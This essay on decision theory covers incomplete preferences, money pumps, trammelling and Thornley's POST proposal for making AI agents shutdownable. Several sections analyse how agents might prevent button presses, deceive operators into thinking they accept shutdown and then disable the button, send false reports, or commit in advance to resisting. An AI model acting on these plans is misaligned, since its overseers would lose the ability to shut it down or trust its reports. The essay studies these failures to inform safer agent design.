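Petersen (2023) defends agents with preferential gaps more formally in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He starts from a rule for single choices that Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*.

Bradley imagines a teacher who ranks three students from rough scores in maths and English. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths and about as good at English, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Bob and Carol are each clearly better than the other at one subject, so the teacher ranks them equal. Ann's and Carol's scores overlap in both subjects, so the teacher doesn't rank them against each other. A transitive ranking would put Ann above Carol, so this one isn't transitive, but Bradley sees nothing irrational in it.

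If all three compete for a prize, the usual rule for incomplete preferences permits anyone to whom the teacher prefers nobody else, so either Ann or Carol could win. Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, has a further step:

1. Eliminate every option to which the agent strictly prefers another available option.
2. Eliminate every remaining option that the agent ranks equal to an eliminated one, and repeat until nothing more drops out.

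The rule eliminates Bob because Ann is better, and Carol because she ties with Bob. It leaves at least one option in every finite set if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. This condition, from the economist Kotaro Suzumura, rules out any cycle of "at least as good as" that includes a strict preference. It allows gaps in the agent's preferences but excludes preferences like the coffee drinker's. When preferences are transitive, the rule permits the same choices as the usual rule.

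Petersen extends the rule to decision trees. Under Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), a plan is acceptable at a choice point if

- it is strongly maximal among the plans still available, and
- at no earlier point did another available plan strictly dominate it.

After swapping A for B in the souring tree, the agent can keep B or move on to A−. Both options satisfy the first condition, but A− fails the second because the agent could have kept A at the start, and it prefers A to A−. In the Precaution Money Pump, B− fails for the same reason at offer 4. The agent can therefore refuse offer 3 without risking B−, and refuse the first two offers without risking A−−. It ends with A or B and pays nothing.

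Petersen distinguishes two kinds of protection. An agent is *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if they never permit it to accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. His main results all concern Suzumura-consistent agents.

| Proposition | Way of choosing | Rule | Chance events | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopic | Strong Maximality | None | Unexploitable |
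| 2 | Naive | DSM | None | Opportunistic |
| 3 | Naive | DSM | Only if their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards | Opportunistic |
| 4 | Sophisticated | Strong Maximality | None needed | **Not always opportunistic** |
| 5 | Sophisticated | DSM | None | Opportunistic |
| 6 | Sophisticated | DSM | Allowed without that restriction | Opportunistic |

The Precaution Money Pump is forcing only for an agent that foresees its own arbitrary choices and guards against them. A myopic agent refuses to pay at the first two offers. Proposition 1 therefore does not contradict Gustafsson, who presents the pump as forcing.

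Propositions 2 and 3 rest on a form of dynamic consistency. If the agent finds a plan acceptable now, it will still find it acceptable as it moves through the decision tree, and any continuation it accepts later belongs to a plan it accepted earlier. The naive agent with the die lacked this consistency. The restriction on probabilities matters when, for example, a predictor decides what to put in a box by forecasting what the agent will do once it sees the contents. A naive agent with complete preferences has the same difficulty there, so Petersen doesn't attribute it to gaps in the agent's preferences. A sophisticated agent with DSM can handle such cases.

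The sophisticated agents in propositions 4 to 6 use a procedure from Rabinowicz, rather than Gustafsson's cautious rule, that splits the problem at each tie. For each tied option, the agent works out what would be best overall if it took that option, and then it compares the solutions. But Strong Maximality alone doesn't always protect such an agent. Petersen explains that backward induction compares options locally, and an option that is acceptable among a few may become unacceptable when another is added. For example, A− is acceptable next to B, but not next to both A and B. DSM fixes this by continuing to apply the earlier comparison.

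### How much separability the agent gives up

Thornley relies on resolute choice to protect agents with gaps in their preferences. Petersen's results suggest that these agents don't need to be resolute, because naive and sophisticated agents also succeed. But DSM's second condition makes an agent's choice depend on plans that are no longer available. An agent offered B or A− may take either if it never had A, but must take B if it gave up A. McClennen's separability condition requires the agent to find the same options acceptable in both cases, so Petersen's naive and sophisticated agents violate separability, while McClennen's naive and sophisticated agents satisfy it.

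They violate only half of it, however. Separability implies two things about a later choice point:

- The agent doesn't accept an option there that it would reject if a new problem began at that point.
- The agent doesn't reject an option there that it would accept if a new problem began at that point.

The resolute agent with the die breaks both, because it keeps B and rejects A but would do the opposite in a new problem. An agent with DSM breaks only the second. It rules out some options it would otherwise have accepted, but anything it chooses would also be acceptable in a new problem.

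This explains why Thornley can defend plans for agents with incomplete preferences and still criticise Kendiukhov's defence of resolute choice. Thornley's objection was that a resolute agent must either act against its preferences or change them. An agent that keeps B instead of moving to A− does neither. Gustafsson can still object that A is a sunk cost by then, but the agent has no preference for departing from its plan.

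A POST agent must give up at least that second half to avoid dominated plans. Gustafsson's Dual-Souring Money Pump, which he takes from Hammond, shows why. The agent first decides which of two pairs to choose from, either A− and B or A and B−. By Thornley's definition of preference, an agent that satisfied separability would choose randomly from whichever pair it picked. If both options were equally likely, it would end up with A− or B− half the time, although the same option without the loss was available in the other pair. It couldn't avoid this risk by picking its pair carefully, because neither pair is safer. An agent that follows DSM or the Caprice Rule takes B from the first pair or A from the second.

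The agent must therefore remember the options it has given up. This is in slight tension with Thornley's method of training POST agents, which gets them to choose randomly between trajectory lengths partly by keeping them from remembering which lengths they chose in earlier episodes. The two are compatible only if the agent can remember earlier options within an episode while forgetting its choices in previous ones.

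In a sense, then, Thornley and Petersen are both right, depending on what "resolute" means. An agent with preferential gaps must let options it has lost affect its choice, but it needn't pass up something it now prefers.

### Lotteries over incomparable outcomes

When a decision tree includes chance events, rules against dominated plans are not enough to guide the agent, because it must first decide which lotteries are worse than others. Suppose a fair coin flip determines how long the POST agent will run, and a trader offers to replace one lottery with another.

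| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Long run, 10 coins | Short run, 5 coins |
| Swap | Short run, 4 coins | Long run, 9 coins |

However the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the two lotteries' outcomes. But Swap offers the same chances of a long and a short run as the other lottery, with one coin fewer in each. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) examines such cases, which philosophers call opaque sweetening.

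Two principles conflict here. *Statewise Maximality* permits the agent not to prefer Hold, because Hold doesn't give it a preferred outcome in either state. *Stochastic Dominance* requires the agent to prefer one lottery to another if, for every possible outcome, the first is at least as likely to yield something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to. The agent must therefore prefer Hold under Stochastic Dominance.

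Whether the agent needs a plan to avoid a sure loss depends on which principle it accepts. If it has no preference between Hold and Swap, it may accept Swap, and the trader can then offer it a long run with 8 coins on heads and a short run with 3 on tails. Making both exchanges leaves it two coins poorer in every state, so the Caprice Rule excludes that plan on either principle. But the rule excludes a single exchange only if the agent accepts Stochastic Dominance, in which case the agent prefers Hold and can refuse Swap without a plan.

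Francis and Gustafsson side with Stochastic Dominance. Their opponents argue that an agent may adopt the attitude it knows it would have with full information, and that a fully informed agent wouldn't prefer Hold's outcome to Swap's. But we can't always adopt such attitudes. Before a coin toss, we should be indifferent between a gamble that pays a bonus on heads and an otherwise identical one that pays it on tails, even though we know that full information would make us prefer one of them.

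Another argument for Statewise Maximality is that preferring Hold can't get the agent a final outcome it prefers. One way to develop this idea is to ignore states in which the agent has no preference, and rank a lottery higher if it is better in some state and worse in none. Francis and Gustafsson show that this produces a cycle. Take three equally likely states:

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
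|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | A+ | B | A |
| G2 | A | A+ | B |
| G3 | B | A | A+ |

G1 beats G2 in state 1, and the agent has no preference between them in the other two states. Likewise, G2 beats G3 in state 2, and G3 beats G1 in state 3. The agent would then have the coffee drinker's problem, and DSM couldn't solve it. But this counts against the stricter ranking rule, and someone could accept Statewise Maximality without that rule.

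Francis and Gustafsson's positive argument is about an agent that can't compare an apple with an orange. If one side of a fair coin brings an apple and the other brings poison, the agent shouldn't care which side brings which. The same is true for an orange and poison. From these two cases, transitivity and the *Sure-Thing Principle*, by which an agent comparing two gambles should ignore states where they give the same result, they derive that the agent also shouldn't care which side brings the apple and which the orange. If the POST agent had the same attitude, it would be indifferent between Hold and a lottery with Hold's two outcomes reversed. The reversed lottery is one coin better than Swap whichever side lands up, so by transitivity the agent would have to prefer Hold to Swap.

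People who defend Allais preferences won't accept the Sure-Thing Principle, since those preferences violate it. The argument also doesn't carry over to POST agents, because it needs an outcome, poison, that is worse than both the apple and the orange, and POST agents have nothing that corresponds to it. A POST agent has no preference between runs of different lengths, so no run can be worse than both a long one and a short one.

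Thornley reaches the same verdict by adding a separate condition, which is that an agent with no preference among the possible results of a lottery prefers not to give something up to shift the probabilities among them. Someone who likes five flavours of ice cream equally well, for example, wouldn't bribe the shop to bias the wheel that picks one. Thornley expects training to produce this trait, since an agent without it would waste its user's money. A POST agent with this trait prefers Hold to Swap.

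The dispute also bears on independence. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) proposes *Negative Dominance*, the principle that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers at least one possible outcome of the first to at least one of the second. He proves that this principle conflicts with independence if an agent has gaps in its preferences over a rich enough range of outcomes, and suggests giving up independence.

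Francis and Gustafsson would rather give up Negative Dominance. They describe someone choosing between a job with $160,000 and 35 days of vacation and a gamble with an even chance of either a job with $100,000 and 55 days or one with $200,000 and 5 days. The gamble averages $150,000 and 30 days, less than the first job on both counts. Suppose she hasn't settled whether a day off is worth $1,000 or $4,000 to her. At $1,000 the job with the highest salary is best, and at $4,000 the one with the most vacation is. She doesn't prefer the first job to either of the others, yet it seems reasonable for her to prefer it to the gamble.

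If Lederman is right, agents with gaps like hers also have a reason to violate independence. They could then face the same pump as the agent with the die, and to escape it they might have to turn down an option they prefer. The POST agent's preference for Hold doesn't create this problem, because it prefers the long run with 10 coins that Hold might bring to the one with 9 that Swap might bring.

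## Does keeping to plans make incomplete preferences complete?

To avoid dominated results, a POST agent sometimes has to act as if it had no preferential gap. Suppose it has swapped A, the long run with 10 coins, for B, the short run with 5. It must then always turn down A−, the long run with 9, just as an agent that preferred B to A− would. By Thornley's definition, an agent prefers what it reliably chooses, so the POST agent seems to have acquired a preference for the short run.

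The reverse case is more worrying. If the agent has swapped B for A, it must turn down B−, the short run with 4 coins, and so reliably chooses to keep running. Petersen calls this process trammelling. An agent with complete preferences ranks some runs above others of a different length, which gives it a reason to influence when it shuts down. If trammelling filled enough gaps in its preferences, an agent built not to care when it shuts down would come to care about it.

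### The pressure to fill the gaps

Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent gains by filling the gaps in its preferences if they are *strongly incomplete*, meaning that it prefers one option to a second but has no preference between either of them and a third. POST agents have strongly incomplete preferences because they prefer A to A− but have no preference between either of them and B.

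Wentworth's *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (2023) applies the argument to a shutdown button. Suppose a fair coin gives the agent A− on heads and B on tails. It then gets one free offer, which is B for its A− or A for its B. Before the toss it has four plans:

| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Never swap** | Long run, 9 coins | Short run, 5 coins |
| Always swap | Short run, 5 coins | Long run, 10 coins |
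| Always take the long run | Long run, 9 coins | Long run, 10 coins |
| Always take the short run | Short run, 5 coins | Short run, 5 coins |

Under the veto rule the agent never swaps. If it committed itself to both swaps, it would have the same even chance of a long or a short run, with one more coin in the long one. But it would then act as if it preferred A to B and B to A−.

When the chances are uneven, the commitment has to be random. Suppose the agent starts with A− 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. It can trade A− for B two times in three when it starts with A−, and always trade B for A when it starts with B. It then ends with A− in 20% of cases, B in 40% and A in 40%. It still has a long run 60% of the time, but most of its long runs now bring 10 coins.

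However the coin lands, the agent doesn't end up with something it prefers to what it held. So the commitment counts as an improvement only if we accept Stochastic Dominance, which Francis and Gustafsson defend, because Statewise Maximality alone isn't enough. Thornley can't easily reject Stochastic Dominance, because he wants his agents to prefer Hold to Swap in the earlier example, which has the same structure.

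The people in charge of the agent wouldn't see this as an improvement. It would keep running when they would have shut it down, and shut down when they would have left it on. Keeping the overall proportion of shutdowns the same doesn't help them, because they want to decide each case themselves.

Thornley's reply was the Caprice Rule, which lets the agent get the extra coin without filling the gaps in its preferences. But in this example the rule excludes never swapping, the only plan that leaves the timing of shutdown alone, so the agent gets the coin by interfering with that timing.

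This happens only because the swaps are free. If each swap cost a coin, always swapping would lead to a short run with 4 coins or a long run with 9, which is worse than never swapping. The agent could then avoid interfering with shutdown without choosing a dominated plan.

Wentworth also objected that an agent may not know which trades it will be offered. Thornley answered that the agent can work with probabilities. Suppose it thinks that if it swaps A for B, it has an even chance of being offered A+ (the long run with 11 coins), which it would accept with probability p. Its first choice is then between A and a lottery that gives A+ with probability p/2 and B otherwise. It avoids dominated plans by following any preference it has between these two. If it is unaware that A+ might be offered, it may miss out on A+, but it won't know that it did, so the loss gives it no reason to change its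 preferences.

Wentworth and Lorell point out that a far-sighted designer or training process could still fill the gaps in a short-sighted agent's preferences. Thornley accepts this, but notes that it helps only if some trades are more common than others. Suppose a short-sighted agent will face one of two trees. In the first, it misses A+ if it stops at A. In the second, it misses B+, a short run with 6 coins, if it stops at B. If the trees are equally likely and the agent chooses A with probability p, it misses the better outcome with probability ½p + ½(1 − p), which is ½ whatever p is. But if the first tree has a probability of 60%, always choosing B reduces the risk to 40%. Training that offers some trades more often than others could therefore push an agent to fill a gap.

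### Does a plan fill the gaps at the start?

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen argues that an agent that knows its decision tree isn't trammelled by Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM). He uses Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they require, and those it actually makes. In the souring tree, the agent's preferences permit from the start plans that end in A or B, but not A−. When it later refuses A−, it is only carrying out the plan it picked. Petersen compares it to a mule that can't rank hay against water. The mule picks a direction arbitrarily, and once it sets off we can predict where it will end up.

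Wentworth objects that keeping to a plan only moves the completion to the start, because once the agent has picked a plan, it acts as though it had complete preferences that fit that plan. If the plan ends with the shutdown button unpressed, the agent will prevent people from pressing it, even though it might have picked a different plan.

Petersen replies that the path an agent takes doesn't reveal a preference. If it picks B from A, A+ and B, it might still pick A+ the next time. He adds that the options it was permitted to choose also matter, because an agent that finds several outcomes acceptable has no reason to shift the odds between them. He agrees that this isn't enough to make the agent accept shutdown, and relies on the other conditions in Thornley's proposal for that.

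Petersen and Thornley also mean something different by a gap than Wentworth does. They test for one by asking whether the agent chooses arbitrarily between two options. For Wentworth, an agent with a gap won't trade either option for the other. An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to disable its shutdown button would pass the first test and fail the second, and the second is closer to what people want from the agent.

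Wentworth's objection seems right about what an agent does once it has a plan. Thornley also asks whether an agent that reliably takes B over A− would spend resources to get B instead of A−, as agents usually do for things they prefer. DSM can make an agent do this. Suppose an agent can stop at once with B, the short run with 5 coins. If it goes on, its operators will shut it down early with 4 coins, unless it spends one of its 10 coins to stop them and gets a long run with 9. Under DSM, an agent that has gone on can't accept the short run with 4 coins, because it could have had the one with 5, so it spends the coin to avoid shutdown every time.

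### Options the agent didn't foresee

Petersen's argument about permitted plans doesn't work if the agent is unaware of some of its options. Suppose it thinks it is choosing only between A and B, takes B, and then discovers that it can swap B for A−. Refusing the swap can't have been part of its original plan, because it had never considered A−. Petersen accepts that this refusal is trammelling. He extends DSM so that an agent also rejects an option if it knows that something better was available before its decision tree grew, which rules out A−.

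He then limits how far this can go. If the tree grows but no new outcomes appear, the agent can still choose arbitrarily among all the outcomes that were acceptable at the start. For trees with new outcomes, he sorts outcomes into *comparability classes*. The agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class, but no two from different classes. For a POST agent, each class contains all the runs of one length. The result is then:

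**If there are n comparability classes, there are at least n outcomes among which the agent's choice will always remain arbitrary, however its tree grows.**

These are the best outcomes in each class. The agent can't have given up anything better than the best long run, because no other long run is better and it can't compare long runs with short ones. So its past choices can't rule that run out.

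The result assumes that preference and comparability are both transitive and that the trees contain no chance events. Comparability is transitive for POST agents choosing between definite runs, but not for most ordinary gaps in preference. Someone who can't rank an apple against an orange may still rank an apple plus a thousand dollars above both. Petersen suspects that chance events wouldn't change his main conclusions, but he leaves them to later work.

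He describes the result as an upper bound on how much completion can occur, set by the number of mutually incomparable options. This overstates the result, which protects n outcomes but doesn't limit how many other gaps the agent fills. Suppose runs are either long or short and bring between 1 and 100 coins. The result protects only the two runs with 100 coins. An agent that gives up the long run with 100 coins for a short run with 5 must then refuse every long run with 1 to 99 coins that it later discovers. It has filled 99 gaps, all in favour of the short run. If it had given up the short run with 100 coins for a long one, it would refuse 99 short runs instead.

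### What trammelling can't change

Thornley accepts that resolute agents with gaps are trammelled in money pumps. In a comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, he argues that this needn't make them resist shutdown, because trammelling turns gaps into preferences but never removes or reverses existing preferences.

For rules like DSM and Caprice, this follows from transitivity, as before, because a past choice that rules out an option also rules out everything the agent likes less than that option.

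If an agent already prefers not to resist shutdown, trammelling therefore can't make it resist. Thornley expects it to have this preference because resistance usually costs something. We can see how this works by adding uncertainty to the example in which the agent pays to stop its operators:

| Choice | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Don't pay | 90% chance, 4 coins | 10% chance, 10 coins |
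| Pay | 10% chance, 3 coins | 90% chance, 9 coins |

The agent has one more coin if it hasn't paid, no matter when shutdown comes. Thornley's proposal includes a condition called Timestep Dominance, which requires the agent to prefer not paying here. Having given up B earlier can't reverse that preference. In the version without uncertainty, each choice led to a run of a definite length. The agent had no preference between those runs, so DSM determined its choice.

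A commenter on the same post replied that resistance might be free. An agent could use idle computing time to take control of the button, and sending its operators a false report might take less effort than gathering accurate data. The agent may then have no existing preference against resisting, and trammelling could lead it to interfere, as it did with the free swaps.

### Is every undominated agent a utility maximiser?

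Some critics of incomplete preferences claim more generally that any agent that avoids dominated plans is really maximising a utility function over whole histories. A commenter on Petersen's article suggested that, if so, we might as well build an agent with complete preferences that behaves the same way.

For a single tree, we can always find such a function by giving utility 1 to every history that the agent's plan might lead to and 0 to every other history. The plan then has an expected utility of 1, and no plan can do better. But this also works for a dominated plan. If we give utility 1 to the histories in which the agent pays a trader for nothing, an agent that pays is maximising utility too. The claim is true of every agent in a single tree, so we can't use it to predict what this agent will do in the next one.

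The claim becomes more informative if one function has to fit the agent's choices in several trees, and if it depends only on what the agent ends up with. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* uses comparisons like these to tell the two kinds of agent apart:

| Options | What the POST agent may take | What the utility function needs |
|---|---|---|
| A, A+, B | A+ or B | u(A+) = u(B) |
| A+, B, B+ | A+ or B+ | u(A+) = u(B+) |
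| B, B+ | B+ | u(B+) > u(B) |

No function can satisfy all three conditions. An agent that is indifferent between a long run with 11 coins and a short run with 5 would reliably choose early shutdown if the short run had 6 coins instead. The POST agent would still choose randomly between the two runs.

A critic might reply that all of an agent's choices belong to one long tree. Suppose the agent chooses the terms of two runs, picking first between A and B+ and then between A+ and B. It may end up with A and A+, B+ and A+, or B+ and B. It can't end up with A and B, because B+ and A+ would be better. A utility function over whole pairs can fit these choices by assigning 1 to each acceptable pair and 0 to the other. But if the value of a pair is the sum of the values of its two runs, the acceptable pairs can be equally good only if u(A) = u(B+) and u(A+) = u(B). That is impossible, because A+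 must be worth more than A, and B+ more than B. The critic can therefore keep a utility function for the whole history, but not one that values each run separately and so predicts the agent's choices in a new pair.

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) mentions an old defence of completeness, that "people, in the end, make choices". The POST agent also always makes a choice, but its choices don't fit a single ranking. An observer can see this only from repeated choices across several sets of options, and only by assuming that the agent is rational in some respects. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out exactly which rationality conditions an agent must satisfy for small changes to its options to reveal incompleteness.

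The same test applies to the resolute agent with the die, whose preferences are complete but violate independence. In the tree with the fee, she refuses to pay and keeps B, the even chance of $3 million, if E occurs. An expected-utility maximiser would do the same if $3 million were worth more than twice as much to it as $1 million.

We can explain her plan in any single finite tree with a utility function that increases with money. Because her weighting function is convex, choosing at random among several plans is never worth more to her than the best of them. So any random mixture of the available plans that gives her a better chance than her own plan of reaching one level of money gives her a worse chance of reaching another. It follows from a standard result on linear inequalities that some increasing utility function ranks her plan at least as high as every other.

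But if a stranger offers her a simple choice between A and B, she takes A, the sure $1 million. An expected-utility maximiser would do that only if $3 million were worth less than twice as much as $1 million, so no single utility function for money explains both choices. With the POST agent, the evidence was that a small improvement didn't settle a random choice. She, by contrast, chooses reliably each time, but her choice depends on what else might have happened. Someone who watches her in only one tree can't distinguish her from an expected-utility maximiser, but a developer can compare the choices that copies of an artificial agent make in different trees.

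## Plans and the shutdown button

Developers who train a POST agent want to be able to shut it down. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) takes up a task from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, which is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A game-playing program easily meets the first two requirements because it doesn't know about the button and couldn't reach it. An agent with a web browser and a general understanding of the world might disable the button, hide behaviour its operators would dislike, or copy itself to another server.

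Thornley derives resistance to shutdown from six conditions. One of them is backward induction, which a resolute agent gives up. If the result depended on that condition, resolute choice might solve both the shutdown problem and the money pump.

### Thornley's theorem

The agent has three options. If it chooses Leave, it doesn't touch the button, and someone will press it with probability g. Prevent lowers that probability to f, and Cause raises it to h. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once and gets a lottery P. If nobody does, it carries on and gets a lottery U. The three options affect only the probability of P and U, and the agent satisfies six conditions:

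| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available |
| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would choose next after each action, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action gives it |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it has interfered with the button |
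| Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't care how probability is divided between them |
| Transitivity | The same as in expected utility theory |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a larger chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a smaller one |

This agent reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers U to P, and Cause if it prefers P to U. By backward induction, each action amounts to a lottery over P and U, and by Better Chances the agent wants the action that makes its preferred outcome most likely.

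So the agent leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between U and P. Thornley shows that this is rare when preferences are complete and transitive. For example, suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long run, and prefers more facts for a given length. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long run.

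A further theorem concerns patience. Suppose the agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and doesn't mind missing a day on which it would have discovered nothing. Then it would give up today's 50 facts to avoid being switched off before it can discover tomorrow's 101. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on the governance of AI agents, points out that an agent needs patience and the ability to discriminate between options to be useful, but that both can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

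### Ranking whole plans

Thornley doubts that giving up backward induction could help, because an agent that violated his condition wouldn't think even one step ahead. But a resolute agent plans for the whole tree. If it is confident that it will carry out its plan, it may even satisfy Thornley's condition, since it can predict its next choice.

Whether it does matters little, because we can reach the theorem's conclusion by comparing whole plans. Take any plan that begins with Leave, and let U be the lottery the rest of the plan leads to if nobody presses the button. If the agent prefers U to P, it ranks a plan that begins with Prevent and continues in the same way higher, because that plan gives it a better chance of U. If it prefers P to U, it ranks the plan that begins with Cause higher, because that one gives it a better chance of P. A plan that begins with Leave can therefore be top-ranked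 only if the agent has no preference between U and P.

For example, suppose an agent will have a short run with 5 coins if someone presses the button and a long run with 9 coins if nobody does. It values every coin equally, whatever the length of the run. The probability of a press is 90% if it chooses Leave and 10% if it chooses Prevent. If the agent maximises expected coins, it values the plan with Leave at 5.4 and the plan with Prevent at 8.6. If it weights probabilities as the agent with the die does, it values them at 5.21 and 8.27. Either way, it adopts the plan with Prevent, and being resolute only makes it more certain to carry that plan out.

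Resoluteness could help the operators in one case, where they can tell which plan the agent has adopted and will start it only if that plan is to leave the button alone. Leaving the button alone is then better for the agent than never running, and a resolute agent would keep to that plan even when it later had a chance to interfere. But if the agent can deceive the operators, its highest-ranked plan will be to pretend to accept their condition and then disable the button.

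### What POST changes

A POST agent has no preference between a definite short run and a definite long one, so the theorem does not apply to that choice. But an agent can rarely be certain when it will shut down, so Thornley (2025) extends POST to lotteries. The agent has preferences only between *same-length lotteries*, which give positive probability to exactly the same lengths.

Allowing shutdown and resisting it are usually same-length lotteries, even if early shutdown is very likely under one and very unlikely under the other. Thornley argues that a competent agent never gives any length a probability of zero. If an agent gave a length zero probability and updated its beliefs in the standard way, no evidence could change its mind. It might also accept a bet in which it would lose everything if the run had that length and win nothing otherwise.

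A POST agent can therefore have a preference about resisting shutdown, and its designers need it to prefer not resisting. Thornley gives an example in *The Shutdown Problem*, an online essay with almost the same title as the 2024 paper. The agent can leave the button alone or block it. Blocking lowers its utility by 1 unit at the first step but makes a longer run more likely.

| Option | Shutdown at step 2 | Shutdown at step 3 | Expected total |
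|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 90% chance, utility 1 | 10% chance, utility 3 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Block | 10% chance, utility 0 | 90% chance, utility 2 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

An agent that maximises its expected total blocks the button. But for any given shutdown time (column), Leave is better by 1 unit. Block has the higher expected total only because it makes the longer run more likely.

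Thornley's condition of *Timestep Dominance* requires the agent to prefer a lottery to any that it timestep-dominates. One lottery timestep-dominates another if its expected total utility, given shutdown at a particular step, is at least as high for each possible shutdown step and higher for at least one. The agent must therefore prefer Leave to Block, so it won't pay to block the button.

The condition doesn't follow from POST alone. The agent also must not give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference among them, which is the trait that made it prefer Hold to Swap in the earlier coin example. Thornley expects that training an agent to choose randomly between lengths will make Timestep Dominance easier to instil, because the agent will then have nothing to gain from changing the odds.

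### Neutrality+

Timestep Dominance doesn't settle many ordinary choices. Suppose an agent earns money for its user and can either take $1 now or invest to earn $3 at the next step. The agent has a 1% chance of shutting down before the investment pays off. Taking the dollar is better by $1 if the agent shuts down early, and investing is better by $2 if it shuts down later. Neither option timestep-dominates the other, so Thornley needs a further condition to ensure that the agent invests.

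He calls this condition *Neutrality+*. For each length l, let u_l be the utility function that represents the agent's preferences among lotteries over runs of that length, and let X_l be what lottery X yields given that the run has length l. If X and Y are same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths, the agent must reliably choose X over Y whenever

Σ u_l(X_l) > Σ u_l(Y_l),

where the sums run over those lengths. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in the formula. Probabilities still matter within each length, for example if a long run might bring either a large profit or a small one. Taking the dollar scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. In the earlier example, Leave scores 1 + 3 = 4 and Block scores 0 + 2 = 2.

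To add utilities for runs of different lengths, we need a common scale. Developers can set one by training the agent to be indifferent between particular gambles. Suppose a gamble gives even odds of a short run and a long run. If the agent is indifferent to whether an extra dollar arrives in the short run or the long one, a dollar counts equally in both.

The same kind of indifference is the main device in Thornley's proof. We can illustrate the idea with the investment:

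1. Change the investment so that the two lengths are equally likely and the long run brings $2.80 instead of $3. The agent prefers the original, because it is at least as good at each length and better at one, and a change in the odds of the lengths doesn't compensate for the lost 20 cents.
2. Now move $1.40 from the long run to the short one, so that each brings $1.40. The lengths are equally likely and dollars count equally in both, so the agent is indifferent to the move.
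3. The result is better than taking the dollar at both lengths, so the agent prefers it. By transitivity, it also prefers the original investment to taking the dollar.

An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ behaves like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't influence when it will shut down, though it needn't believe this itself. It may know exactly how to disable its button, but it gives no weight to the resulting change in the odds when it chooses. Developers can also adjust the common scale so that the agent acts as though early shutdown were unlikely and plans for the long term.

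### What resolute choice contributes

Resolute choice does not produce any of these preferences. Its only role in Thornley's proposal is to protect the agent from money pumps, which gives the agent one less reason to fill the gaps in its preferences.

The agent may fill its preference gaps for other reasons, or for no reason. Thornley points out that agents generally have a reason to preserve their preferences, since they will achieve less of what they want if those preferences change. But this seems to give them no reason to preserve a gap. Filling the gaps is also a way to avoid dominated plans, and an agent could choose it even though another way is available.

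He tentatively suggests that Timestep Dominance could stop the agent from filling its preference gaps. Rewriting its preferences would use some resources, and a new preference between long and short runs wouldn't improve its results for any particular run length. If that is right, the agent's existing preferences would lead it to prefer keeping the gaps to filling them.

Money pumps may also be less of a problem for an agent with these gaps than they seem. Neutrality+ ranks all same-length lotteries with finitely many lengths. If a deployed agent chooses only among such lotteries, its preferences over them are complete, and traders have no gaps to exploit. The gaps matter mainly in training, where developers can offer runs of definite lengths.

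### A plan to resist shutdown

An agent can avoid every dominated plan and still interfere with its shutdown button. The agent that maximises expected coins does this when it chooses Prevent. A neutral agent can do it too, because of a problem that Thornley, following Soares and colleagues, calls "managing the news".

Suppose an agent will have earned $2 by step 3 and is about to learn whether its prospects are good or bad, with equal odds. If the news is bad, it will earn nothing more and shut down at step 4. If the news is good, there is an 80% chance that it will shut down at step 3. Otherwise it will earn another $3 and shut down at step 4. The agent could resist after good news, which would reduce the chance of shutdown at step 3 from 80% to 20%. To Thornley's case we can add a cost of 10 cents for resisting. Before the news arrives, the plans compare as follows:

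| Plan | Average, given shutdown at step 3 | Average, given shutdown at step 4 | Neutrality+ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never resist | $2.00 | $2.50 | 4.50 |
| Resist after good news | $1.90 | $3.29 | **5.19** |

Resisting raises the average for late shutdowns because more of them follow good news. The agent therefore ranks the plan to resist higher, although it gives no weight to run length itself. Neither plan timestep-dominates the other.

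Once good news has arrived, the agent will have $2 if it is shut down early and $5 if it is shut down late, provided it doesn't resist. Resisting would leave it with 10 cents less in either case, so its preference reverses and it now prefers not to resist.

This reversal violates independence. The choice after good news has the same structure as the choice between A and B after event E, and mixing both options with the bad-news branch reverses the agent's preference. Thornley argues that this is unlikely to matter in practice, because an agent that can't bind itself in advance won't resist when the time comes. To resist, it would have to build something like a robot that resists on its behalf, which takes resources. In this example, the agent would pay up to about 42 cents at the start for such a robot.

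But a resolute agent doesn't need a robot, because it can adopt the plan to resist and carry it out after good news, even though it would then prefer to allow shutdown. The sophisticated agent is safer here unless it can buy the robot cheaply. Thornley argues that the agent can keep its preferential gaps because it sticks to its plans, and that managing the news is a minor problem because it is hard to bind oneself. These two arguments conflict if the agent is resolute in McClennen's full sense.

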